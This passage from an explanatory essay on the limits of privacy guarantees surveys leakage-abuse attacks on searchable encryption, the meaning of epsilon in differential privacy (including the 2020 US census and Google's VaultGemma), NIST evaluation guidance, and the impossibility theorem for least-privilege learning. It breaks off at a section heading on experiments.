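| merger | no | yes | no | no |

The operator cannot see this table but has learned from a former employee that "invoice" is the only word that occurs in exactly three emails. The firm searches for a word, and the server returns emails 1, 2 and 4. The operator now knows that the firm searched for "invoice", that these three emails contain the word, and that email 3 does not.

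The encryption has worked exactly as its designers proved it would. If a second collection had "payroll" wherever the first has "invoice", a search for "payroll" there would have the same leakage, so the operator could not tell the two views apart. The operator learns which word was searched from the former employee's remark, which is not part of the scheme.

"Holiday" and "lunch" each occur in two emails, so the operator cannot tell searches for them apart by counting results. But an operator who also knows that "holiday" appears only in emails that mention invoices can infer that a search returning emails 1 and 4 must be for "holiday", and one returning 1 and 3 must be for "lunch". A search with a single result must be for "merger", probably the word the firm most wanted to keep secret.

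### Leakage-abuse attacks

Attacks that exploit permitted leakage without breaking the encryption are called leakage-abuse attacks. In *Access Pattern disclosure on Searchable Encryption*, Islam, Kuzu and Kantarcioglu (2012) carried out what they believed was the first systematic study of the danger. Their example is a collection of documents about baseball. The words "New", "York" and "Yankees" often occur together, so searches for them stand out because their results overlap heavily. "New" and "York" also occur together without "Yankees", so an attacker can tell which of the three searches is for the team's name.

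Their attack does the same for many words at once. The attacker has a table M that gives, for each pair of words, the probability that a document contains both. If R_i is the set of documents returned by search *i*, *n* is the number of documents, and a_i is the attacker's guess at the word, the attacker looks for the guesses that minimise

Σ ( |R_i ∩ R_j| / n − M(a_i, a_j) )²

over all pairs of searches. Finding the best assignment exactly is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for large cases. Islam and colleagues used simulated annealing, a procedure that changes the guesses at random and mostly keeps the changes that improve the fit.

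They tested the attack on 30,109 emails sent by employees of the energy company Enron and made public by a US regulator during an investigation. In 150 artificial searches for words drawn from the 1,500 most common, the attack identified nearly 80 per cent of the words searched for, even when the attacker knew none of them beforehand. No experiment took more than 14 hours on a desktop computer.

The attack's weak point was the table M, which the attacker knew exactly in every experiment except one with added noise. In 2015, Cash, Grubbs, Perry and Ristenpart repeated the attack with a table made from separate documents. *Revisiting Leakage Abuse Attacks* (Blackstone, Kamara and Moataz, 2020) reports that the repeated attack did not identify a single search. The attack became effective only when the attacker had about 95 per cent of the client's own documents.

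Cash and colleagues then designed a better attack, Count. It uses the number of documents each search returns, which revealed "invoice" in the example, and how often the results of two searches overlap.

### How realistic are the attacks?

Blackstone and colleagues collected results for attackers who know part of the client's data. The figures below are for common words in the Enron emails. An attacker using the first version of Count also needed to know some of the searches, unless they had all the documents.

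| Attack | Share of documents known | Searches identified |
|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues, as repeated in 2015 | 70% | 5% |
| Count, first version | 75% | 0% |
| Count, first version | 80% | 40% |
| Count, later version | 75% | 40% |
| Subgraph attacks of Blackstone and colleagues | 5% | at least 20% |

Blackstone and colleagues doubt that an attacker could obtain 75 per cent of a client's data. The client usually deletes its own copy after uploading, leaving only the encrypted copy on the server. An attacker might steal emails that the client had downloaded in earlier searches, but a client with room to store three quarters of its data could search most of it on its own machine. The 2012 attack and Count also identified none of the search words when these occurred in fewer than 20 emails, even if the attacker had every document. Blackstone and colleagues concluded that both attacks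 are mostly of theoretical interest.

They did not conclude that leakage is harmless. As the last row of the table shows, their own attacks needed far less data. Most of these attacks use only the sizes of the returned documents, so they also work against searches that rely on oblivious RAM, which many researchers had recommended in response to the earlier attacks. In another of their attacks, the attacker plants 4 to 16 kilobytes of text in the collection and can then always recognise a chosen search. This is plausible for email, because anyone can send the firm a message.

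Giraud, Anzala-Yamajako and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Passive Leakage-abuse Attacks Against Symmetric Searchable Encryption*, report that an attacker who knows 1 per cent of the documents can uncover more than 70 per cent of the content of 90 per cent of the documents. The schemes they attacked are of a kind found in commercial cloud products and leak more than SSE-1 does. A follow-up, *No Such Thing as a Small Leak*, found that the attacks worked on a wider range of data, but poorly on some types.

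The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they assume different leakage and different prior knowledge. The evidence from the Enron emails is fairly reassuring for a client who searches for rare words in documents that no outsider has seen, but much less so for a client who receives emails from strangers.

### How designers responded

Islam and colleagues proposed a defence along with their attack. The client sorts the words into groups of at least α and adds false matches to the index until all the words in a group return the same documents. In the four-email example with α = 2, the firm could group "invoice" with "holiday" and "lunch" with "merger". It would add email 2 to the results for "holiday", so that both words in the first group returned emails 1, 2 and 4. "Lunch" and "merger" would both return emails 1, 2 and 3. Even an operator with the full index could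 then identify a word from its results with a probability of at most 1/α, which is one half in this example. However, the firm would have to download and discard some irrelevant emails.

The paper adds its own negative guarantee, that the defence works only against this type of attack. An operator who knew how often the firm searches for each word might still tell a search for "invoice" from one for "holiday".

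Later designers tried to reduce the leakage itself. Blackstone and colleagues devised a scheme that hides how often the results of different searches overlap, and recommended others that hide the amount of data returned. Shang, Oya and colleagues (2021), in *Obfuscated Access and Search Patterns in Searchable Encryption*, blurred the access and search patterns instead of hiding them completely. For collections that change over time, designers now aim for forward and backward privacy, which *Leakage-Abuse Attacks Against Forward and Backward Private Searchable Symmetric Encryption* (2023) describes as breaking the link between searches and updates for the same word. Schemes with this property still leak the number of matches and the overlap between them, according to *Improved Leakage Abuse Attacks in Searchable Symmetric Encryption with eBPF Monitoring* (2026).

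As designers have added more flexible kinds of search, attackers have targeted those too. *S-Leak* (2025) presents an attack on searches for several words at once, and *Leakage-abuse Attack Against Substring-SSE with Partially Known Dataset* (2025) presents one on searches for parts of words.

### Complete about information, incomplete about harm

The firm could have learned from the definition in 2006 precisely what the operator would see, but not whether the operator could work out that the firm was searching for "merger". That depends on how common the word is, what else the firm searches for, and what the operator already knows, none of which the leakage function describes. Differential privacy, by contrast, limits what a published result adds to an attacker's knowledge, whatever the attacker knew before.

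Giraud and colleagues observe that designers prove searchable encryption schemes secure for an explicit leakage profile, but that it remains hard to tell how much an attacker can infer from that leakage in practice. *A Leakage-Abuse Attack Against Multi-User Searchable Encryption* (2017) argues that researchers had widely overestimated the security of schemes with several users. They seem to have believed that leaking slightly more than the access pattern would make attacks only slightly more powerful.

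Researchers can also discover new consequences of a leak long after designers have declared it. *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies encrypted vector search, which finds records by meaning instead of by keyword. Vector search represents each record as an embedding, a list of numbers, and returns the records whose embeddings are closest to that of the query. Some encrypted versions hide the records and embeddings but still let the operator see the access pattern, which here is the identifiers of the records returned.

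Records that often appear together in search results tend to be about the same subject. Zhang and colleagues therefore link every pair of records that appear in the same results, and give more weight to pairs that usually appear together. The links reveal groups of related records, but to learn what each group is about, the attacker needs either the labels of a few records or an estimate of how common each subject is. In a medical database, the operator might work out which patients' records concern the heart without decrypting any of them.

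With labels for 1 per cent of the records, the attack correctly labelled, on average, the following shares of records in four collections of text or images: 84.3, 64.9, 47.0 and 27.8 per cent. With only an estimate of how common each subject was, it correctly labelled 66.9 per cent in AG News, a collection of news articles, and 36.1 per cent in Yahoo Answers. The damage from the same declared leak therefore varies greatly with the data. A client would have to try the attack on its own records to find out how exposed they are.

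### What the operator can see outside the model

The proof covers only what the definition includes in the view. *Rethinking Searchable Symmetric Encryption* (Gui, Paterson and Patranabis, 2021) points out that the vast majority of papers consider leakage only from the encrypted index. These papers leave document retrieval to a separate storage system, which they usually do not specify. A scheme can therefore hide the matching identifiers in the index and still reveal them to the operator when the client fetches the documents.

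Gui, Paterson and colleagues (2023), in *SWiSSSE*, report that leakage from the whole system can break almost all of the most advanced schemes. They respond with a security definition that covers access to the documents as well as the index. The schemes in the 2020 version of *SWiSSSE* put results into buckets to hide their number, and write documents back to the server after a delay to disrupt the access pattern. The broader definition still does not cover everything.

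The view in the 2006 definition omits timing, for example. An operator can see when each search arrives, and a burst of searches by a firm's lawyers at midnight may suggest that a deal is close, whatever the search terms are. The view also omits physical side channels, through which a running machine leaks information, such as its power consumption or the radiation that worried Saltzer and Schroeder. If someone can recover the secret key by measuring the power that the firm's computer uses, the proof offers no protection. Software can also expose information that the usual threat models omit. The 2026 attacks in *Improved Leakage Abuse Attacks in Searchable Symmetric Encryption with eBPF Monitoring* collect such leakage with eBPF, a Linux facility for observing the operating system's activity.

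The definition specifies what the view contains, so a careful reader can tell that these threats are out of scope. The gap that Gui and colleagues found is harder to notice, because a client may reasonably assume that a proof about searching also covers how the results are delivered.

Curtmola and colleagues also explicitly limit their guarantees to an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol correctly while its operator tries to learn from what passes through it. They note that known techniques can protect against a server that deviates from the protocol, though these add overhead. Without those techniques, a firm has no guarantee that its server won't quietly leave the merger email out of the results.

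## Differential privacy and what it does not promise

For years, organisations that wanted to share personal data relied on anonymisation, which means removing or replacing identifying details before publishing the data. In 2006 the internet company AOL published search histories with numbers in place of users' names. Two *New York Times* reporters, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller, identified user 4417749 from her searches. Netflix published its subscribers' film ratings without names, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that anyone who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings, as a colleague might from casual conversation, could often find that person's whole record.

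Hall and colleagues use such cases to show how a research field came to accept its failures. Some organisations had treated anonymisation as permission to do anything with sensitive data, including putting it online. Researchers had voiced doubts for some time, but most people took the risk seriously only after seeing successful attacks, and by then nobody could withdraw the data.

"Anonymised" described what a publisher had removed from the data, not what an attacker might already know. An employee at Netflix who worried about colleagues comparing films therefore had no threat model to consult. Removing identifying details can also fail because the list of details to remove may be incomplete. Publishers know to remove names, but Latanya Sweeney identified people in US medical data from their dates of birth, genders and postcodes, which look harmless individually.

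### The definition

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. It limits how much any one record can affect a published result, rather than sorting details into safe and dangerous ones.

Suppose that a clinic wants to publish statistics about its patients, one of whom is Ana. Call the clinic's database D, and call the same database without Ana's record D′. Two databases that differ in one record are neighbours. Let M be the procedure, partly random, that turns a database into a published result. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours in either order and every set S of possible results,

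Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) allows a small extra difference. If both are close to zero, the clinic would publish much the same thing with or without Ana's record.

Publishers usually satisfy the definition by adding random noise. Suppose that 41 patients have a certain disease if Ana is in the database and 40 if she is not. The clinic draws its noise from a Laplace distribution, so that when the true count is c, the probability density of publishing the number y is proportional to e^(−ε|y − c|). Dividing the density for 41 by the density for 40 gives

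e^(ε(|y − 40| − |y − 41|)).

The distances from y to 40 and to 41 never differ by more than 1, so the ratio never exceeds e^ε, whatever number the clinic publishes. The noise has an average size of 1/ε. With ε at 1, the published count is typically off by one patient, and with ε at 0.1 it is typically off by ten, so stronger privacy makes the count less accurate.

A clinic with n patients could pick one record at random, publish it in full, and still satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it exposes a patient every time. A publisher therefore needs a δ far smaller than 1/n.

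The inequality holds for every possible result, whatever an attacker knows or does. It limits what an observer can infer, whereas a leakage function lists what the observer sees. The guarantee covers even an attack that uses a database nobody has compiled yet, as long as the threat concerns the effect of one record.

### What a value of epsilon allows

Suppose that an observer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that Ana's record is in the database. The odds are 1 to 99. After seeing the published result, the observer updates them by Bayes' rule:

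new odds = old odds × Pr[result | Ana present] / Pr[result | Ana absent].

When δ is zero, the definition limits the fraction on the right to e^ε. With ε = 1, the odds can rise to at most 2.718 to 99, a probability of about 2.7 per cent. The probability can also fall, to as low as about 0.37 per cent. The table gives the upper limits for other values of ε.

| ε | Largest factor by which odds can rise | Highest probability, starting from 1% | Highest probability, starting from 50% |
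|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 88.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 60.0% | 99.3% |
| 19.61 | about 330 million | more than 99.9999% | more than 99.9999% |

Some versions of the definition treat two databases as neighbours when one record differs between them, rather than when one record is missing. The same arithmetic then limits what an observer can learn about the contents of Ana's record. Both versions of the calculation assume that the other records give no clue about Ana's.

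Values of ε are hard to interpret intuitively. Judson and Feigenbaum compare a fair coin with one that lands heads nine times in ten. The probability of tails is 0.5 for the fair coin and 0.1 for the other, a ratio of five. The two coins therefore count as "indistinguishable" at an ε of about 1.61, although someone flipping them repeatedly would soon tell them apart.

### The dispute over the 2020 US census

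The US Census Bureau has a legal duty to keep people's answers confidential, and in 2020 it used differential privacy to meet it. Judson and Feigenbaum report that it set a global ε of 19.61. The number is so high partly because ε accumulates, and a census produces a huge number of statistics. If a publisher releases one result with an ε of 1 and another with an ε of 2 from the same data, the guarantee for both together is an ε of 3.

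At an epsilon of 19.61, the formal bound alone guarantees residents almost no privacy, because it allows an observer to go from a faint suspicion to near certainty. Judson and Feigenbaum make the same point in economic terms. Differential privacy limits how much including a person's data can change their expected gain or loss, and here the limit is a factor of over 300 million.

They explain the definition in its pure form, where δ is zero, and give no δ for the census. A full statement of the guarantee needs a value for δ, but adding one would not solve the problem with the bound, since a positive δ can only weaken the guarantee.

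Most of the public criticism came from people who wanted more accuracy and would have preferred an even higher ε. In lawsuits and articles, they accused the Bureau of giving up a great deal of accuracy for a negligible gain in privacy. Noise that is trivial for a city can be large relative to the count for a hamlet, and some feared that small communities would disappear from the statistics.

In documents supporting a court filing, the Bureau replied that differential privacy is "mathematically grounded", which lets statisticians understand fully what they can release and how much privacy they can provably offer. Judson and Feigenbaum accept this, but point out that it omits the choice of limits, a social question that mathematics cannot settle. They still agree with the method's defenders. Earlier approaches had no provable balance between accuracy and privacy, and they consider it almost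 certain that using differential privacy for the census brought "meaningful privacy gains".

A further defence is that a bound describes the worst case, in which an attacker makes perfect use of every published statistic, and actual leakage may be lower. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that researchers often estimate such bounds to be rather loose. This argument is reasonable, and the noise in the census tables may well defeat every practical attack. But it relies on what particular attackers have failed to do, which is weaker evidence than a proof and similar to the grounds on which people once trusted anonymisation.

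There is also no agreed way to choose ε. Judson and Feigenbaum quote the Bureau's researchers on an earlier project, for which staff graphed the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. The group picked a value that made the results accurate enough, then tripled it so that they could release more from the same data without going back to a policy committee. In a study of early deployments elsewhere, some practitioners admitted that they had chosen ε arbitrarily.

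### Harms outside the promise

Even with a tiny ε, differential privacy does not prevent some harms. The standard example is a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that Ana smokes then raises her premium. This harms Ana, but it does not violate differential privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without her record.

Judson and Feigenbaum add a complication to a similar case. Ana's premium would still have risen if she alone had refused to take part, but if every smoker had refused, nobody would have found the link and no premium would have risen. Differential privacy limits the harm from each person's decision to take part, but not from all their decisions together. It probably could not do otherwise, because a definition that prevented people from learning facts about smokers would also prevent them from learning that smoking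 is dangerous. The same distinction matters when people use a learned representation to infer attributes of its subjects.

Correlated records cause a different problem. In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued that nobody can guarantee both privacy and useful results without assumptions about how the data arose. Suppose Ana lives with four other people, and a disease is so infectious that either all five have it or none does. A health agency publishes the number of cases in the household with Laplace noise and an ε of 1. The true count is 0 or 5, so the odds that Ana is ill can change by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148. An observer who thought Ana had a 1 per cent chance of being ill could raise that estimate to 60 per cent.

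The agency has kept its promise, because changing Ana's record alone would change the count by only one. In the definition's defense, withholding her record would not have protected Ana, since the other four would still have revealed her illness. But Ana wanted to keep her illness secret, and it may not console her that her own record contributed little to its discovery.

The promise also weakens when one person's data fill several records. If the clinic keeps a record for each visit and Ana has visited five times, an ε of 1 per visit amounts to an ε of 5 for Ana. The clinic can fix this by treating databases as neighbours when they differ in all of one patient's visits, but it must then add more noise. The household problem has no equally simple fix, because the clinic would have to know whose records depend on whose.

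### Secrets in text

Anyone using differential privacy has to decide what counts as a record. This is fairly easy for a table of patients, but Brown and colleagues argue that there may be no good choice for text, because people use language to share information with each other.

They give the example of Alice, who texts Bob about her divorce. Bob asks her about custody of the children and later tells Charlie about the divorce. Whether a record is a single message or everything one person has written, removing Alice's record leaves Bob's messages. Even if a record is every conversation Alice took part in, removing it leaves the one between Bob and Charlie. A model can therefore be insensitive to any one of these records and still learn about the divorce from the others.

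Private information may also be about someone who wrote none of the text. Brown and colleagues found an Enron email in which an employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague. She did not work for the company, so a guarantee for each author would protect her husband's text and the colleague's, but it would have no unit for the text about her.

Protection also declines as more people share a secret. A guarantee of ε for one person weakens to kε for a group of k people. But a widely shared secret can be just as sensitive. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for over a year before publishing anything. With an ε of 1 per journalist, the bound for a group of 300 would allow the odds to change by a factor of e^300, a number with 131 digits.

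Ideally, Brown and colleagues want a guarantee for each secret, so that a model behaves the same way whether or not Alice's divorce is mentioned in its training data. But someone would then have to identify every secret and every allusion to it, and differential privacy is attractive partly because it avoids that task. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models on text that its writers explicitly meant for the public. A page that anyone can open does not necessarily qualify, since it may contain leaked emails or a post that its writer thought only friends would read.

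This standard is demanding because a model would have to reveal information only to the right people in the right context, which humans often fail to do. Brown and colleagues accept that the formal guarantee holds however the records are related, and that training with differential privacy is better for users than training the same model without it. Differential privacy suits a search history, for example, because the secrets in it usually appear only in one person's data. But they dispute whether "private" fairly describes a language model with such a guarantee.

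### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. In the technical report *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) call it the largest model with public weights trained with differential privacy from the start. Developers often apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune an existing model. The report warns that this leaves the original training text unprotected, and that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

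The team trained the model in small steps:

1. They selected a random batch of about 518,000 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long.
2. For each sequence, they computed a gradient, the change to the parameters that would help the model predict that sequence.
3. They shrank any gradient above a fixed size, so that no sequence could have too much influence.
4. They combined the gradients, added random noise and adjusted the parameters.

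After 100,000 repetitions, the guarantee was ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. If we ignore δ, an observer who is initially 1 per cent confident that the training data included a particular sequence can become at most 6.9 per cent confident by studying the model.

The guarantee applies to individual sequences, not to whole documents or people. The team split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together, so a 3,000-token letter takes up at least three units. They also sampled some documents repeatedly, up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. The report states that repeated sequences count as separate units. Under the standard rule for groups, seven copies of a sequence have a joint ε of 14, which allows the odds to change by a factor of 1.2 million, and a joint δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

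Even for one sequence, δ is less negligible than it looks. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 12.7 billion sequences, and 1 divided by 12.7 billion is slightly less than the guarantee's δ. A procedure that published one randomly chosen sequence in full could therefore satisfy the same ε and δ. Training with noise does not do this, so the calculation is not evidence of a leak, but ε and δ alone do not rule one out.

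Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a Google blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, write that if information about a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain relevant information, the model will generally be able to provide it. They add that protection for each user would be a better choice where developers can clearly match data to users.

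This is a good negative guarantee, and a reader can apply it to new threats. The promise covers a confession in a single short blog post but not a rumour about a private individual on 400 web pages, however damaging. Cases in between are harder. Somebody whose address appears on five pages would have to calculate what ε means for five sequences, and would first have to know how often those pages occur in training data they cannot inspect.

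The team also tested the model for memorisation. They took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. A match was exact if every token was the same and approximate if up to 10 per cent differed. Earlier Gemma models reproduced a detectable share of the samples, while VaultGemma reproduced none. This is encouraging, especially as VaultGemma used an older training recipe from Gemma 2. But the test covered only verbatim and near-verbatim copying, and a model can reveal that Alice is divorced without copying any text from its training data.

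The guarantee also does not cover the text used to build the vocabulary of the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The report describes the tokenizer as "non-private" because the team reused the one from earlier Gemma models. Nor does the guarantee cover data that other developers later use to fine-tune VaultGemma. A hospital that trained the model further on patients' letters would need to apply differential privacy again to protect those letters.

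The protection reduces accuracy. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2 per cent, compared with 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size without differential privacy. Its developers judge its overall usefulness comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that VaultGemma's answers were also less factual on average, scoring 43.2 per cent on AI topics against 51.9 for Gemma 3 1B, and 39.5 on science against 50.4. The models differ in other ways, including their training recipes, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap. It would explain some of it, because the training method treats secrets and obscure public facts alike, and the model should not learn either from a single sequence.

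Google DeepMind's product page for VaultGemma gives the same ε and δ and mentions that the guarantee is at sequence level. Above them is the line "Helps ensure privacy compliance". A compliance officer who reads only this page will not learn that the model can repeat private facts that occur in many sequences, or that a sequence is 1,024 tokens long.

### How to evaluate a claim of differential privacy

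The US standards institute NIST has published advice for people in the compliance officer's position. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which followed a December 2023 draft, is intended to help readers judge what differential privacy does and does not promise, including in machine learning. NIST's announcement says the guidelines should help customers assess claims such as a vendor's assurance that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. Differential privacy limits how much an observer can learn from a record's inclusion, so no value of ε above zero justifies the word "impossible".

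Near and colleagues arrange the things to check in a pyramid and call common pitfalls "privacy hazards". Nextgov's *NIST issues guidance on a mathematical approach to data privacy* (2023) explains the three levels as they stood in the draft. The top level is ε, the strength of the formal guarantee. The middle level covers the algorithms and whether developers have implemented them correctly. The bottom level covers the conditions in which an organisation collects and stores data, including access controls and who is trusted under the threat model.

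The order is useful because each level depends on the ones below it. Suppose the clinic publishes its count with an ε of 0.1, which is a strong guarantee. If a programming error leaves out the noise, the proof does not apply to the program the clinic is running. If the noise is correct but a thief copies the database, that noise does nothing to protect the stolen records. In slides on the draft, NIST illustrated the second problem with a hacked server and warned that differential privacy does not necessarily protect stored data. It also warned of systemic bias, because noise affects small groups more.

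The VaultGemma technical report gives ε, δ and the unit of protection, and describes the algorithm in detail, but an outsider still has to trust that Google implemented it correctly. The guarantee covers only what others can learn from the finished model, not Google's own access to the raw text, which it held throughout training.

### Who can read the limits

An expert can derive all these limits from the definition, but lawyers and regulators usually cannot. Judson and Feigenbaum worry about these non-experts and argue that important choices often lie in three kinds of technical detail: heuristic models, which simplify a problem so that researchers can prove something about it; assumptions that researchers believe but have not proved; and numerical parameters such as ε.

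Judson and Feigenbaum identify several ways in which parameters such as ε can mislead. A parameter is obscure, and people outside the field may not realise that it matters. Its mathematical notation can make a social choice look like a scientific finding. Nobody can prove a choice of ε wrong on technical grounds alone, because people disagree about what counts as a violation of privacy and how much accuracy is worth giving up to prevent one. Researchers have also paid less attention to choosing ε than to the theory. A 2020 survey counted about 225 variants of differential privacy but, by their account, dealt with the selection of ε in a short paragraph.

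Even careful explanations of differential privacy can leave the hard cases out of the main text. A well-known primer for non-technical readers concentrates on values of ε up to 1, where the guarantee is easy to interpret, and mentions the much larger values used by Apple and the Census Bureau in a footnote. A legislator could understand the main text perfectly and still have the wrong idea of what the census guaranteed.

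If a law required companies to use differential privacy but did not set ε, δ or the unit of protection, a company could comply without protecting people, for example by choosing an ε of 20 with a single sentence as the unit. Judson and Feigenbaum compare this danger to how the US government once weakened exported encryption products by requiring short keys while leaving the design intact.

They propose that researchers write surveys for practitioners that set out the models, assumptions and parameters a technique depends on and explain their social consequences. They also discuss a public register of the ε values organisations use, an idea from Dwork and others. A register would let a regulator see that one company's ε is ten times another's, but to judge whether either value protects anyone, the regulator would also need to know what each company counts as a record.

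## Least-privilege learning and the proof of its limits

Differential privacy suits statistics about many people, but some services have to learn something about one person, such as whether the face in front of a phone belongs to its owner. Least-privilege learning is a proposal for revealing that fact and nothing else. The phone runs the first layers of a neural network on the photograph and sends their output, a list of numbers called a representation, to a company's server instead of the photograph itself. The server then computes the answer from the representation. Supporters hope engineers can train the network so that the representation is useful for this task but not for guessing other facts, such as the owner's race.

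The name comes from Saltzer and Schroeder, who advised in 1975 that programs and users should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Brown, Martinez-del Rincon and Miller applied the idea to machine learning in 2022. They wanted a representation to contain information relevant to its purpose "and nothing else". Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues first defined this goal precisely in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024). They then proved that, under an assumption about the data, a representation cannot both be highly useful and satisfy the definition. Hall and colleagues cite this paper as an example of progress towards negative guarantees.

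Song and Shmatikov had already given grounds for doubt in 2019, when they found that the features a network uses to classify gender also reveal race. An engineer might respond by training the network to hide race. Stadler and colleagues asked more generally whether any training method could hide everything except the answer to the task.

### What the definition requires

Let X be a person's data, such as a photograph, and let Y be the label, the correct answer to the task. The phone computes the representation Z from X. S is any attribute an attacker might try to infer, including one nobody has named.

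Stadler and colleagues first try a strict rule under which the representation Z must not help anyone guess any attribute other than Y. The rule fails because an attribute that matches Y in almost every case is formally a different attribute, so a representation that helps someone guess Y also helps them guess the near-copy.

The strict rule is also too demanding. People who use a service have to accept that the company learns the label and whatever can be inferred from it, which the paper calls the fundamental leakage of the task. In the paper's dataset of face photographs, the labels "Attractive" and "Male" correlate at −0.31, so a company that receives only the attractiveness label still learns something about gender.

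The final definition compares an attacker who knows the label with one who also has the representation. Both make the best possible guess. The representation satisfies the least-privilege principle with parameter γ (gamma) if, for every attribute S,

Pr[guess at S from Z and Y is right] / Pr[guess at S from Y alone is right] ≤ 2^γ.

If γ is 0, the representation tells the attacker nothing beyond the label, and if γ is 1, it can at most double the attacker's chance of being right. The paper measures usefulness on the same scale, by how much more accurately the label can be guessed from the representation than by always giving the most common answer. Raising accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent is a factor of 1.8, or a usefulness of log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85.

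Because the definition covers every attribute, a small γ would protect people even from inferences nobody has thought of yet. It would not prevent every harm, since the definition allows the fundamental leakage. It also limits only the attacker's average success across the population, which is a weaker guarantee than protecting each person in the worst case.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible photographs and labels, and that every label has some chance of being right for every photograph. Stadler and colleagues consider the second assumption realistic when labels are subjective, as with "smiling", or when the people who assign them make mistakes. It fits their opening example of face verification less well, because whether a photograph shows a phone's owner is a matter of fact, and a clear photograph may leave little doubt.

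Under these assumptions, a representation that satisfies the principle with parameter γ cannot have a usefulness greater than γ. The proof has five steps:

1. A formula gives the most that Z can reveal about any attribute of X. For each value z that the representation can take, find the photograph most likely to produce it, and add up these probabilities. The total leakage is log₂ Σ_z max_x P(z | x).
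2. If the attacker already knows the label, the formula is the same except that the maximum covers only photographs that could have that label.
3. By assumption, every photograph could have every label. Knowing the label therefore rules out no photographs, and the leakage beyond the label equals the total leakage.
4. The phone computes Z from the photograph alone, so Z cannot reveal more about the label than about the photograph. Usefulness is therefore at most the total leakage.
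5. The total leakage equals the leakage beyond the label, which is at most γ. Usefulness is therefore at most γ too.

The paper calls the third step surprising, since one would expect the leakage to shrink once the attacker knows the label. The result is an impossibility theorem because it holds however engineers train the network.

### A smile detector

The paper contains no worked example, but an invented one illustrates the theorem. Suppose half of all photographs show a curved mouth and half show a straight one. Human raters label 90 per cent of the curved mouths and 10 per cent of the straight ones as "smiling". The phone sends only the shape of the mouth. Knowing that shape raises the accuracy of the best guess at the label from 50 to 90 per cent, a factor of 1.8.

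The phone seems to reveal very little. Someone who knows the label can already guess the shape correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the representation raises this to 100 per cent, a factor of only 1.11. But the definition also covers contrived attributes. Suppose each photograph comes with a numbered ticket. The number is drawn at random from 1 to 9 if the raters' label fits the mouth, and is 10 if it doesn't.

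Someone who knows only the label finds all ten numbers equally likely, so their guess is right 10 per cent of the time. Someone who also knows the shape can see whether the label fits, and guesses correctly with probability 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1 = 20 per cent. The leakage factor is therefore 2, which exceeds the usefulness factor of 1.8.

The phone could reduce the leakage by sometimes sending the wrong shape:

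| Shape sent correctly | Accuracy on the label | Usefulness factor | Correct guesses at the ticket | Leakage factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 1.8 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 75% | 70% | 1.4 | 15% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 10% | 1.0 |

The leakage disappears only when the phone sends the shape at random and the representation is useless.

### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, but not that gender or race does. The attribute that the paper uses to explain its result is artificial, like the number on the ticket, which no real attacker wants to know. It divides each possible input into many fragments of roughly equal probability.

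The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption about labels. If the raters' label failed to fit the mouth in one photograph in 10,000, a ticket with 10,000 numbers would still give a leakage factor of 2, although the attacker's chance would rise only from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent. If the label always fitted, knowing the shape would be the same as knowing the label, and nothing more would leak. Stadler and colleagues prove that, in general, perfect least privilege is possible if the data determine the label exactly. Readers can miss the theorem's assumption because the abstract on the review site OpenReview states the trade-off without it, while another version adds "under realistic assumptions on the data distribution".

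The definition measures leakage beyond the *true* label. In the smile example, the shape of the mouth is also the phone's best guess at the label, so a phone that computed the answer itself and sent only that answer would have the same leakage factor of 2. Its maker could reasonably reply that the company receives only the result of the computation, but a phone that does the whole computation doesn't need to share a representation.

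Stadler and colleagues also use their definition to test the hope that least-privilege learning would lose less accuracy than differential privacy. They compare it with local differential privacy, in which each person's device adds noise to their data before sending it. With parameter ε, no output may be more than 2^ε times as likely for one input as for another. They prove that this guarantee implies the least-privilege principle with γ = ε, and conclude that least-privilege learning can't be an alternative that loses less accuracy.

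This conclusion goes further than the proof. Usefulness has the same upper limit under both definitions, but one may allow results closer to that limit. In the smile example, the phone can always send the true shape when γ = 1, which gives 90 per cent accuracy. Under local differential privacy with ε = 1, it must send the wrong shape at least a third of the time, so the accuracy is at most about 63 per cent. Least privilege allows higher accuracy here because its guarantee is weaker.

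### Experiments on faces and hospital records

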